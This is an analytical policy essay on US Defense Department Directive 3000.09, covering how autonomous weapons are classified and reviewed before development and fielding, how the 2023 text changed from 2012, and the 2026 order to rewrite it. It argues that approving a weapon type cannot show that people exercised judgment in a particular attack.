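# Autonomous weapon reviews before fielding and human judgment in particular attacks

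## From weapon design to attack: who decides what, and when

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some governments review such weapons before their forces receive them, and American reviewers check, among other things, whether the people who use the weapon will be able to exercise judgment over the use of force. How much judgment those people then exercise in a given attack depends on the commanders who send the weapon into an operation, the orders they work under and the operators who switch it on.

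The American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking how the department would limit the risks of a revision that shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language account of reporting by the Washington Post.

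This section follows a hypothetical loitering munition through the process. A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to dive into. The US Army wants this one for use against tanks, and the designers give it two settings. With the video setting, an operator watches the camera feed and picks a tank, and the munition homes in on it. With the map setting, the operator draws a box on a map, sets a time limit and launches, and the munition strikes whatever its software classifies as a tank inside the box. Some real weapons come close to it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Israeli Harpy, which from the early 1990s could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters by itself, and the V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025 and which can reportedly select and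 engage targets with no operator involved.

### Three kinds of weapon

The Department of Defense classifies these weapons by the operator's role after activation. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human input. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can do the same, but an operator can intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. Academic writers often refer instead to a human "in the loop", which roughly matches the semi-autonomous category, or "on the loop", which is closest to the operator-supervised one.

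A weapon can contain a good deal of automation and still count as semi-autonomous, provided that the operator decides what to attack. Its software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the warhead in. Fire-and-forget missiles also count if the tactics for using them make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the chosen targets when it switches on.

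So the category depends on what it means to select a target. Under the department's definition, a specific target group must be discrete, so a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies but a particular model of tank does not. The imaginary munition works semi-autonomously when its operator picks a tank on the screen, but autonomously when the operator draws a box and launches, because "any tank in this box" describes a class.

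The distinction gets harder to apply in the field. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm after a tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and doing so would arguably cut the link to the choice a person made at the start.

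Orders can also change whether a weapon operates autonomously or semi-autonomously. The American company Anduril makes the Altius drones, which can recognize and track targets and coordinate with one another under a single operator. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each target, so a weapon that might plausibly run autonomously is semi-autonomous in practice. The Turkish Kargu-2 may have shifted the other way. Its manufacturer, STM, says a human operator is supposed to carry out its precision strikes. After a 2021 United Nations report on the Libyan civil war, some analysts suggested that the drone had attacked convoys and retreating fighters there without a data link to an operator, which would make it fully autonomous. STM disputes this.

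There is also disagreement over what should count as the weapon. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the department should extend the term beyond the drone or missile that strikes the target to include the software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets. Under the present definitions, a program that only nominates targets for people to strike could fall outside the directive.

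### Two approvals before fielding

A combatant commander, the senior officer in charge of American forces in a region or for a worldwide function, may report a need for the munition through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Army then funds laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who guided the directive's 2023 revision, stressed that it "does not, does not, cover" this science and technology phase (Breaking Defense, 2023).

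Before the Army can begin formal development of its autonomous munition, three senior officials must approve it: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For major programs, formal development starts at what the Pentagon calls Milestone B; for others, it starts after the preliminary design review that ends the technology maturation phase. The officials judge a design and a set of plans, since no finished weapon exists yet.

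Engineers then develop the munition, and testers check it, first for design faults and later in conditions as close as possible to combat. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official, oversees the standards for the realistic tests and approves the test plans for the largest programs. Meanwhile, the Army writes the doctrine, tactics and training courses, and must certify that its operators' training prepares them to exercise judgment over the use of force.

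The same weapon needs a new approval before fielding, when the department makes it available for operational use rather than for tests, exercises or experiments. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman sign again, and the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment signs in place of the research and engineering chief. They now have a working weapon and test results, and must verify, among other things, that the weapon's interface, doctrine and training allow people to exercise judgment. Lawyers must also have completed a legal review. A working group drawn from the policy, legal, testing, AI and Joint Staff offices puts together what Horowitz called "the paper package" on which the senior officials decide (Breaking Defense, January 2023).

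The definition of fielding applies however the department buys the weapon, and current plans may test that. In September 2026 Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, a drive to adopt autonomous and robotic systems faster. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, as promising that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the military buys at scale. Combat is operational use even if the buyers regard it as a trial, so under the 2023 text an autonomous prototype would need fielding approval before a unit took it into a fight. The military departments are mostly responsible for requesting that approval. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that they also keep most of the money and execution under the new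 plan.

Many weapons with autonomous functions never go to the senior officials. The department exempts four groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which users intend them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that engage equipment, not people, in order to defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that engage equipment in order to protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations;
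- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, as some forms of electronic jamming do.

Exempt weapons go through the ordinary acquisition process. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines or unarmed drones. The imaginary munition qualifies for none of the exemptions because it hunts targets instead of defending, it is lethal, and a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs the senior review. If the Army later retrained the software to look for trucks as well as tanks, and the change went substantially beyond what the officials had approved, the new version would need both approvals again.

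The Army might also avoid the reviews by waiver, which any of the reviewing officials may request from the Deputy Secretary of Defense in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, counts this among the policy's significant loopholes. Congress has since legislated on waivers, in a notification provision listed in AGORA, a database of AI law, as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The practical effect of the reviews is unclear. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who stated in 2019, seven years after the policy began, that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo one. That statement is now old, and the definitions partly explain it, since militaries can run very capable weapons in a semi-autonomous mode.

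### After fielding

Once units have the munition, the chain of command takes over from the reviewers. The department treats approval and use separately in its rule-making. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up approvals for counter-drone weapons, with legal reviews due within ten days of the reviewers receiving the information they need. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reported that the department said the memorandum did not change the rules on operational use.

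A combatant commander decides whether to use the munition in an operation and how it fits the mission plan. The department expects the commander to use it consistently with its design, testing, training and approval. If a weapon was fielded under one of the exemptions, the commander must not let troops use or modify it in ways the exemption doesn't cover without getting senior approval. Under department policy, a local unit therefore cannot turn a drone fielded as semi-autonomous into an autonomous one just because it finds that convenient.

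That commander's forces also operate under rules of engagement, the orders that set out when, where and against whom they may use force. Directive 3000.09 refers to these rules repeatedly but does not define them, and they differ from one operation to the next. For the imaginary munition, they might forbid the map setting within some distance of a town, or allow it only for an hour after a confirmed sighting of enemy armor.

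The law of war, the body of international law on how armed forces may fight, takes precedence over the rules of engagement. Commanders may direct attacks only at military objectives. They must refrain from an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions to spare civilians. These duties apply to each attack separately. A commander might lawfully launch the munition at tanks in empty desert but break the law by launching an identical one at tanks beside a crowded market.

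Someone lower down, a field commander or the operator, then decides whether to activate the munition for a given place, period and class of target. With the video setting, a person still has to choose the tank after activation. With the map setting, the munition dives once a sensor image matches its model of a tank, so activation is the last point at which a person considers whether the attack should happen. People disagree about whether all the judgments an attack requires can be made at activation, before anyone has seen the target.

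Pentagon planners expect people to be less directly involved in attacks. Joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure American forces use to decide what to fire at, changed in April 2026. The new edition envisions future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets today.

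### Judgment and control

The American standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify how much judgment is required, or when. In 2016 the US Mission to the United Nations described this vagueness as deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon's operating environment. According to Just Security, no formal or agreed definition exists. A person might satisfy the standard by approving each target, or by carefully choosing the area and time of the attack and then letting the munition operate on its own.

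Officials have sometimes described the policy as stricter than it is. A statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* attributes to Directive 3000.09 the position that "a human operator has always been in the loop". But the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system covers weapons that strike without an operator in the loop, and the directive sets out a procedure for approving them. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the 2012 version, which neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop.

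Many other states and campaign groups prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which asks for real human influence over attacks. It sounds more demanding, but its supporters have not agreed on a definition either. The disagreement affects talks in Geneva, where government experts are negotiating a text on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty on especially harmful arms. RTVI reported, citing the Post's anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats removed a provision that a person should check AI-selected targets before a strike. They did so on 4 September 2026, the last day of a session. The text is only advisory so far. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch, quoted in *ШІ отримує більше свободи* by the Ukrainian outlet Glavcom, warned that weak rules could leave machines making life-and-death decisions without human control.

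Both phrases are about what people do in attacks, and the department may know less about that than about how a weapon performed in trials. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results in October 2026. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage and not all of them are weapons, so the result is weak evidence about autonomous weapons in particular. It does make the timing of the senior review matter more, because the three senior officials give their last approval at fielding, before any commander has marked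 out an area for an attack. The judgment they are supposed to protect comes afterwards, which raises the question of what their approval can show about it.

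## What the US review criteria ask, one by one

Three senior officials check an autonomous weapon against seven criteria before formal development, and officials check it against another seven before fielding. Both lists are in the fourth part of the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, under which the officials "will verify" each item. The criteria determine what the officials' approval can show about later attacks. The imaginary loitering munition, with its video and map settings, helps to show what the officials would have to look at.

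### Before formal development

Under the first criterion, the officials must find that the design gives commanders and operators the capabilities they need to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". The processes are "envisioned" because no unit has the munition yet and the Army is still working out its tactics. The officials can examine the design and the Army's account of how people would work with it. Useful evidence would include trials in which soldiers use a mock-up of the control screen to draw a box on the map and decide whether to launch. If the mock-up gave them no way to see what else was in the box, the officials would have a reason to send the design back.

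Next, the officials check that the design keeps each engagement within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must break off or get more input from an operator. Meeting this criterion depends on the weapon's software and sensors. Engineers could show how the munition compares its position with the box and its clock with the time limit, and could simulate an enemy jamming its satellite navigation. If the munition has no radio link on the map setting, it can't get operator input, so it would have to break off when it couldn't stay within the limits.

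The officials then verify that the combination of the software and the plan for using it "accounts for risks to non-targets". Suppose the munition's software sometimes mistakes a tracked excavator for a tank. The Army could retrain the software, or it could keep the software as is and plan to use the map setting only far from construction sites. Either solution might pass, but the second works only if units follow the plan.

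Another criterion requires the design to minimize failures through safety features, protection against tampering and cybersecurity. The department defines failure broadly, to include human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, jamming, decoys and coding mistakes. It uses "minimize" more loosely than usual, to mean reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The natural evidence would be analyses of what could go wrong and how badly.

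For the other criteria at this stage, the officials verify that the Army has plans for realistic testing, that lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review and, if the weapon uses AI, that plans exist to keep it consistent with the department's AI ethical principles and its responsible AI strategy. The defense secretary adopted the five principles in 2020. Under them, people must remain responsible for the AI, limit its bias, understand how they built it and be able to audit that process, test it for defined uses, and be able to switch it off if it misbehaves.

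Some projects would struggle to produce such a plan. In a Government Accountability Office survey reported by KJZZ, officials on four of ten AI projects said their requirements were not aligned with the department's Responsible AI tenets, which evolved from earlier ethical principles. Alissa Czyz, who directed the survey, noted that the tenets come from a memo, not a department instruction. The office that helps teach staff about the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. Weapons that reach the senior officials must be consistent with the 2020 principles to be approved, so a project with no plan for this should fail.

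### Before fielding

By the time of the fielding review, the munition exists, testers have flown it and soldiers have trained on it, so the criterion on judgment is stricter. The weapon's capabilities, interface, doctrine, tactics and training must now "have been demonstrated to allow" commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of judgment, and to use the weapon with care and within the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Drawings and mock-ups are no longer enough, and the best evidence would be records of trained soldiers running realistic missions on both settings, including missions in which they correctly refused to launch.

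The officials can't know what rules of engagement a commander will issue in a future war, so the department refers to rules that are "applicable or reasonably expected to be applicable". The Army would have to guess at likely rules, such as a ban on using the map setting near towns, and show that soldiers could follow them.

The officials also verify that engineers have built in the safety and security features, and that the department has a monitoring regime to detect changes in the operating environment, the data inputs and the weapon's use that could contribute to failures. Evidence of such a regime would be an office assigned to do the monitoring, a supply of data from units and a rule for when to act on it.

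The testing criterion requires tests to "assess" how the weapon performs under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, but sets no score that the weapon has to reach. Other parts of the directive require testing to give "sufficient confidence" that weapons function as anticipated, and make the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Testers must also have shown that programmers can change the software quickly enough to correct unintended behavior that turns up in operations. A timed trial of a software fix could settle whether they can.

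The review at fielding has no separate check on time and area limits or on risks to non-targets. The officials would have to determine from the test record whether the finished munition stays within those limits and does not attack non-targets such as excavators.

Another criterion requires an interface that trained operators find easy to understand, with transparent feedback on "system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. User trials would show whether an interface meets this criterion. But system status means the condition of the machine, such as where the munition is, whether its warhead is armed and how much time it has left, so an operator might understand all of it and still know nothing about the people near the tank.

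For AI, the officials must verify that "deployment and use" will be consistent with the ethical principles and the strategy. They must also verify that lawyers have completed the full legal review. This criterion requires only that the review be complete, but a separate rule requires the military departments to support only weapons that are consistent with applicable law. The speed of a legal review may affect how useful it is. The ten-day target in Hegseth's September 2026 memorandum covers only counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov reported that the memorandum also stops the services from repeating a safety review of a system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.

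The table below lists all fourteen criteria. The evidence column is inferred from their wording, since the department does not list the documents that would satisfy each one.

| Criterion | Key words | What it is a property of | Evidence that would satisfy it | What people can do, or what they did in an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development 1: judgment | "necessary capabilities to allow" | Design, including the interface | Design documents, trials of a mock-up | Can do |
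| Development 2: time and area | "within a timeframe and geographic area" | Software and sensors | Design of the limits, simulations of jamming | Neither: how the weapon behaves |
| Development 3: non-targets | "accounts for risks to non-targets" | Software and concept of employment | Data on mistaken identifications, planned limits on use | Can do, so far as the plan relies on people |
| Development 4: failures | "minimizes the probability and consequences of failures" | Software and hardware | Hazard and cybersecurity analyses | Neither: how the weapon behaves |
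| Development 5: test plans | "Plans are in place" | Test plan | Written plans for realistic trials | Neither: what testers will examine |
| Development 6: AI principles | "plans are in place to ensure consistency" | Policy documents | A plan that covers each principle | Neither: what the program intends |
| Development 7: law | "preliminary legal review" | Legal opinion | The completed opinion | Neither: whether the weapon is lawful |
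| Fielding 1: judgment and care | "have been demonstrated to allow" | Software, interface, doctrine, tactics and training | Records of realistic missions by trained operators | Can do, shown by what they did in trials |
| Fielding 2: safety and monitoring | "A monitoring regime is in place" | Software, hardware and organization | Working safeguards, an office that receives data | Neither at approval; changes in use later |
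| Fielding 3: testing | "under realistic conditions, including possible adversary actions" | Test record | Test reports, a timed software fix | Neither: how the weapon performs |
| Fielding 4: training and doctrine | "available, periodically reviewed, and used" | Training, doctrine and tactics | Manuals, review dates, course results | Can do, shown by what they learned |
| Fielding 5: interface | "readily understandable to trained operators" | Interface and procedures | User trials | Can do |
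| Fielding 6: AI principles | "will be consistent" | Policy and expected use | Policies and assurances | What people will do, as a forecast |
| Fielding 7: law | "has been completed" | Legal opinion | The completed opinion | Neither: whether the weapon is lawful |

### The criteria that come closest to use

No entry in the last column is about what people did in an attack, partly because both reviews come before the weapon's operational use. Some of the wording still seems to cover operational use, most obviously in the training criterion.

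Adequate training, tactics and doctrine must be "available, periodically reviewed, and used by system operators and commanders". "Used" describes conduct, but the conduct is using the training material to understand "the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of the system's autonomy". Before fielding, these operators and commanders are mostly test crews and the first soldiers to take the course. The Army could satisfy the criterion with attendance records, test scores and interviews that show they know, for example, that the munition confuses excavators with tanks. This evidence would not show whether an operator will remember that at night with a column of vehicles on the screen.

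"Periodically reviewed" is awkward for a different reason. An official who signs once, before fielding, can verify that the Army has a schedule for revising its manuals, and perhaps that it has already revised them, but not that it will keep to the schedule. The directive makes the military departments responsible for the later reviews of training and doctrine as part of their general duties.

According to Just Security, "doctrine and policy alone" keep some weapons semi-autonomous, so the operator's choice of each target depends on soldiers following a rule. Officials who approve such doctrine can confirm that it exists and that soldiers have learned it. They also rely on units to obey it, and have only the training record and the discipline of the force to judge whether units will.

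The demonstration of judgment is harder to classify. In a realistic trial, a soldier looks at a screen, considers what is there and decides, so officials do see examples of people exercising judgment. Under the criterion, however, those examples serve as proof that the weapon, the interface and the training "allow" judgment. Twenty sound decisions on a test range would be good evidence that operators can decide well with this equipment, but they would not show whether a different operator exercised judgment in a particular attack.

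The monitoring regime is the only item on either list that has to keep working after approval. It covers changes in "use", and since the department counts human error and faulty human-machine interaction as causes of failure, a generous reading would include changes in how carefully people use the weapon. If operators began to draw larger and larger boxes, a good monitoring office should notice. But the regime is meant to prevent failures, and the department judges how well failures are minimized by the number and consequences of unintended engagements. An operator who launches without looking at the map and happens to hit an enemy tank has caused no unintended engagement, so the office might never hear of it. The senior officials verify only that the regime is in place.

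The AI criterion for fielding has the most demanding wording. The department's first ethical principle is that its personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" in developing, deploying and using AI. The use of AI in a weapon "will be consistent" with that principle only if the weapon's users do exercise judgment; being able to do so is not enough. Read literally, the criterion requires senior officials to verify this before anyone has used the weapon. They can have only a forecast, supported by policies, training records and program managers' assurances. The forecast may be reasonable, but nobody can confirm it until there are attacks to examine.

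### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The 2012 edition had shorter lists, with five criteria for development and six for fielding. It required the officials to "ensure" that the weapon met them, while the 2023 edition requires them to "verify" it. The 2023 edition added the criterion on risks to non-targets, the two on AI principles, the monitoring regime and the requirement for rapid reprogramming. It also added geographic and other limits to a criterion that had previously covered only time.

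The two texts are very close on human judgment. In 2012 a design had to "allow" people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment in the use of force". The 2023 version keeps "allow" but refers to judgment "over" the use of force and adds the phrase about envisioned planning and employment. At fielding, officials in 2012 asked whether the equipment, doctrine and training had "demonstrated the capability to allow" such judgment, and under the 2023 version they ask whether these "have been demonstrated to allow" it. The acknowledgment that reviewers must work with expected rules of engagement is also new, since the 2012 text referred simply to "applicable" rules.

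Two smaller changes affect what people could learn about an attack later. The policy used to call for "traceable" feedback to operators on system status and now calls for "transparent" feedback, which suggests something they can follow at the time more than a record to examine afterwards. The general policy also now calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit, which the 2012 policy did not. Neither review list repeats this requirement directly, although the AI criteria bring in part of it through the traceability principle.

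The department's 2023 policy also dropped a safeguard. The 2012 version required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that a weapon would not start choosing its own targets if it lost communications. The 2023 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon may provide much of the same protection, since such a weapon is "intended to only engage" what an operator has selected, but the old rule explicitly covered lost communications.

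Waivers also became easier to request and broader in scope. In 2012 the three reviewing officials had to request one jointly from the Deputy Secretary of Defense, and it could not cover the legal review. Since 2023 any one of the officials concerned can make the request, and the legal review is no longer excluded. The military departments must still carry out legal reviews under a separate part of the directive, which the waiver does not affect. A waiver would therefore probably remove the senior officials' check that the legal review is complete, but not the review itself.

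In a joint 2023 assessment of the new edition, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic welcomed the added limits on area but found the text weaker in other respects. They noted that testing and training now provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will work as expected, where the previous wording was "ensure". They also objected that the department had deleted references to "control", a word the US has repeatedly opposed in international talks. A Pentagon official, who briefed civil society groups on condition of anonymity, said the department had removed the word for technical accuracy and because people kept asking how control differed from judgment. The critics' example was the phrase "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", which concerned hacking and hijacking. Removing it does little to change an operator's role in an attack,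 though it fits the wider American preference for the word "judgment".

The critics' complaint about the new definition of unintended engagements is less convincing. The 2012 definition referred to force "resulting in damage" to people or objects that operators did not mean to target. The 2023 definition refers to force used "against" them, and the critics feared that this would leave out unintended harm to civilian infrastructure. The official replied that the department had wanted to broaden the definition. In any case, the 2023 definition expressly includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent permit.

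Horowitz told Inside Defense that the revision was "not a major policy change". The department's announcement, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, attributed it to changes in the department and the world and to rules that require directives to be reissued periodically. Outside experts mostly agreed about the substance and focused on the effect on weapons programs. Those who spoke to Breaking Defense thought the department had turned a vague review into a procedure that program managers could follow, without imposing major new limits. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association took the revision as a "green light". The association said the new text appeared designed to make it easier to get autonomous weapons into service.

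### The dispute over "appropriate"

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic also argued that neither edition makes clear what an "appropriate level" of human judgment is or who will determine it.

The United States has said since its 2016 statement at the United Nations that the right level of human judgment has to vary with the weapon and the circumstances of its use. Just Security lists the factors that would determine the level as the weapon's function, the time available to engage, the operating environment and the ways the weapon might fail. This is a good reason not to fix one level for everything, since any single rule would be too strict for some uses or too lax for others. The crew of a ship under missile attack may have only seconds, and requiring a person to approve each interception could sink the ship. An operator whose munition circles over a desert for an hour has time to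 look at every tank.

The reply does not address the second half of the complaint. Even if a standard varies from weapon to weapon, someone can still set it and write it down each time. The 2023 text partly identifies who sets it, because three officials must verify that a weapon allows an appropriate level of judgment, and they can't do that without some idea of the level. The military departments apply the same phrase when they certify training, and commanders then have to interpret it again in operations. No rule establishes whose interpretation prevails, and the criteria do not require the officials to record the level they had in mind.

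The lack of such a record matters more than the lack of a definition. Suppose the officials approved the map setting because they thought an operator would study fresh imagery of the whole box before each launch. If they wrote that down, a commander would know what they had assumed, and anyone later investigating an attack could check whether the operator had done it. If they wrote only that the level was appropriate, neither would be possible. The department already requires officials to document the decision that a weapon is exempt from senior review. The Under Secretary for Policy could ask for similar written reasons here, in the guidance that the directive requires that office to issue.

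Outsiders also have no worked examples to learn from, since the public has not seen any decision by the senior officials about what was appropriate for a particular weapon. At the 2023 briefing, the Pentagon official would not say whether any weapon had gone through the review, because he could not comment on individual systems. Three years later, Just Security knew of no reports that the US had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no direct statement from the department that it had not.

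### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, requires the department to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and review it every year after that. The department previously had up to ten years before it had to renew or cancel a directive, and CSIS notes that US policy on autonomy in weapons had never had a fixed revision cycle. A weapon that takes several years to develop could now pass its development review under one set of criteria and face a different set at fielding.

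The White House gave few instructions about what the update should say. It should account for fast-changing AI, ensure "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, and follow the memorandum's wider policy, which includes removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum does not mention human judgment. It mentions "appropriate human oversight" once, when it complains that America's competitors disregard it. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to "take corrective action as needed". If the department based a new criterion on that definition, reviewers would again be checking for an ability, in this case the ability to monitor and correct the system.

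The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the rewrite could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare, while Just Security argued that the directive needed tighter definitions rather than a wholesale overhaul. Earlier events pointed toward fewer restraints. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon had already decided to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, and had then taken coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

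The deadline passed without a public text. In late September, Segye Ilbo's *AI 무기 전장 확산 속 국제 규범 ‘난항’…11월 후속 논의*, a South Korean account of the Washington Post's reporting, repeated the Post's observation that the 2023 text resembles provisions that American and Russian diplomats reportedly removed from the draft in Geneva. The 2023 review criteria do include reliability and ethics, as the removed provisions did. But they never required a person to review AI-selected targets before an attack, so they resemble the removed provision on that point much less.

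Press coverage through late October 2026 did not report a new version. The department may have finished one without publishing it, and the memorandum also provides for a classified annex on sensitive matters. Until a new text appears, the fourteen criteria from 2023 are the latest available to the public. Program leaders are already describing a different kind of proof that a system is ready. In their October letter on Project Agincourt, quoted by MeriTalk, Owen West and Max Strasiser promised that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and said commanders "must be able to wield them in combat".

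## Being able to exercise judgment and exercising it

West and Strasiser's test for Project Agincourt, that commanders must be able to wield a weapon in combat, concerns ability, and so do the review criteria on judgment. People can have an ability and not use it. Anyone who has clicked "accept" under a page of unread terms had the capacity for judgment, since the text was there to read, and did not exercise it. The same can happen with weapons, which leads to an argument about what the senior officials' approval can prove:

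1. Officials approve a type of weapon, together with its interface, training and procedures.
2. People exercise judgment over the use of force in particular attacks.
3. Troops can use the same approved weapon with a great deal of judgment or with almost none.
4. So the approval does not show that anyone exercised judgment in a given attack.

The conclusion follows from the three claims above it, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. All three need some qualification.

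### What the officials approve

Defenders of the American policy accept that officials approve a type of weapon and not its individual uses. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written after he left the Pentagon, Horowitz (2025) describes the review as "a simple checklist" drawn from existing rules. He writes that a military service only has to prove that troops can use the weapon effectively and legally.

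Software that keeps learning would complicate reviews before fielding. Most AI systems learn from a fixed set of data and then stop changing, so testers can measure what they will do. A weapon that kept learning in combat might come to behave differently from the version they tested, and an enemy could increase the difference with camouflage and decoys. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, certification may then lose its certainty. The type that officials approved would in effect no longer exist. But Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, think that armed forces almost certainly could not put a weapon that rewrites its own program in real time through the testing required before fielding. If they are right, such a weapon should fail the review, and officials will continue to approve only fixed types.

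The officials also approve a way of using the weapon, which commanders must later follow. They might approve the imaginary munition's map setting only for boxes of up to four square kilometers, and only with imagery less than an hour old. This rule would limit what every unit may properly do, but the officials would not learn from it whether a particular company had looked at the imagery.

### Where people exercise judgment

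The claim that people exercise judgment in particular attacks is harder to defend, because the US government does not treat judgment as something exercised at the moment a weapon strikes. Horowitz defines appropriate human judgment as an informed human decision before the use of force. He explains that the government objects to the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies a level of supervision that many precision-guided weapons do not get, let alone unguided ones. On this view, judgment over the use of force is broader than control of a weapon.

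Horowitz imagines an air-to-air missile with AI targeting, used where there are no communications. A commander authorizes the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which nobody can then call back. It switches on its seeker, finds an aircraft and steers into it. Horowitz counts both the authorization and the launch as human judgment, as he would with today's radar-guided missiles. He also describes a harder case, a future uncrewed aircraft that a commander sends into a war zone to shoot down enemy bombers. The only judgment he mentions there is the commander's, made before the aircraft has found a bomber.

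Merel Ekelhof reached a similar view by studying how air forces choose and attack targets, partly through interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, she describes an F-16 pilot's mission to bomb a military compound. The plane carries JDAMs, bombs that steer themselves to satellite coordinates. Before takeoff, the pilot receives a package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of likely civilian damage, the recommended weapons, the aim points and the weather forecast. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already vetted the target.

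It is a rainy night and cloud hides the ground, so the pilot will probably never see the compound. The pilot flies to within range, the bomb's computer suggests when to release, and the pilot presses a switch. The pilot gathers no intelligence about the target and does no legal analysis. When targets turn up unexpectedly, pilots may know even less, sometimes not even what type of target they are attacking.

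The campaign group Article 36 has argued that pressing a fire button because a computer indicates it, without clarity or awareness, is not human control in any substantive sense. One could reply that a pilot pressing the button expects a particular effect on a known target. Ekelhof thinks people should ask instead how the military organization as a whole ensures control over the critical decisions. She describes control as distributed among the people who set objectives, approve targets, estimate civilian harm, choose weapons and weigh proportionality, sometimes before anyone has considered which weapon to use. Her 2019 article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, makes the same case. Just Security gives a similar example from air combat, in which a pilot with seconds to decide fires at an aircraft beyond visual range on sensor data alone and still has meaningful human control.

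Horowitz and Ekelhof are right that judgment does not have to come from one person at the moment the weapon fires. But every judgment in Ekelhof's example concerns that compound and that mission. The officials who approved the JDAM for service, perhaps years earlier, made none of them. The claim should therefore be that people exercise judgment in decisions about particular operations and attacks, and that several people may share it. An investigator who looked only at the pilot would miss most of the judgment in the F-16 mission and could wrongly conclude that there had been none.

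Someone might still count the senior officials as the earliest members of the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, since they thought hard about the weapon. Davidovic (2026) answers a similar objection in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, which is about AI agents built on large language models that would carry out some of those steps. The objection is that human judgment during development and testing is enough. Davidovic agrees that people need not decide at every step, but argues that at some distance from the outcome, their judgment stops serving the purposes for which people want it, such as safety and the ability to assign responsibility. At a minimum, she requires human judgment to be a key part of the explanation and justification of what happened, meaning one of the factors people would ordinarily mention first.

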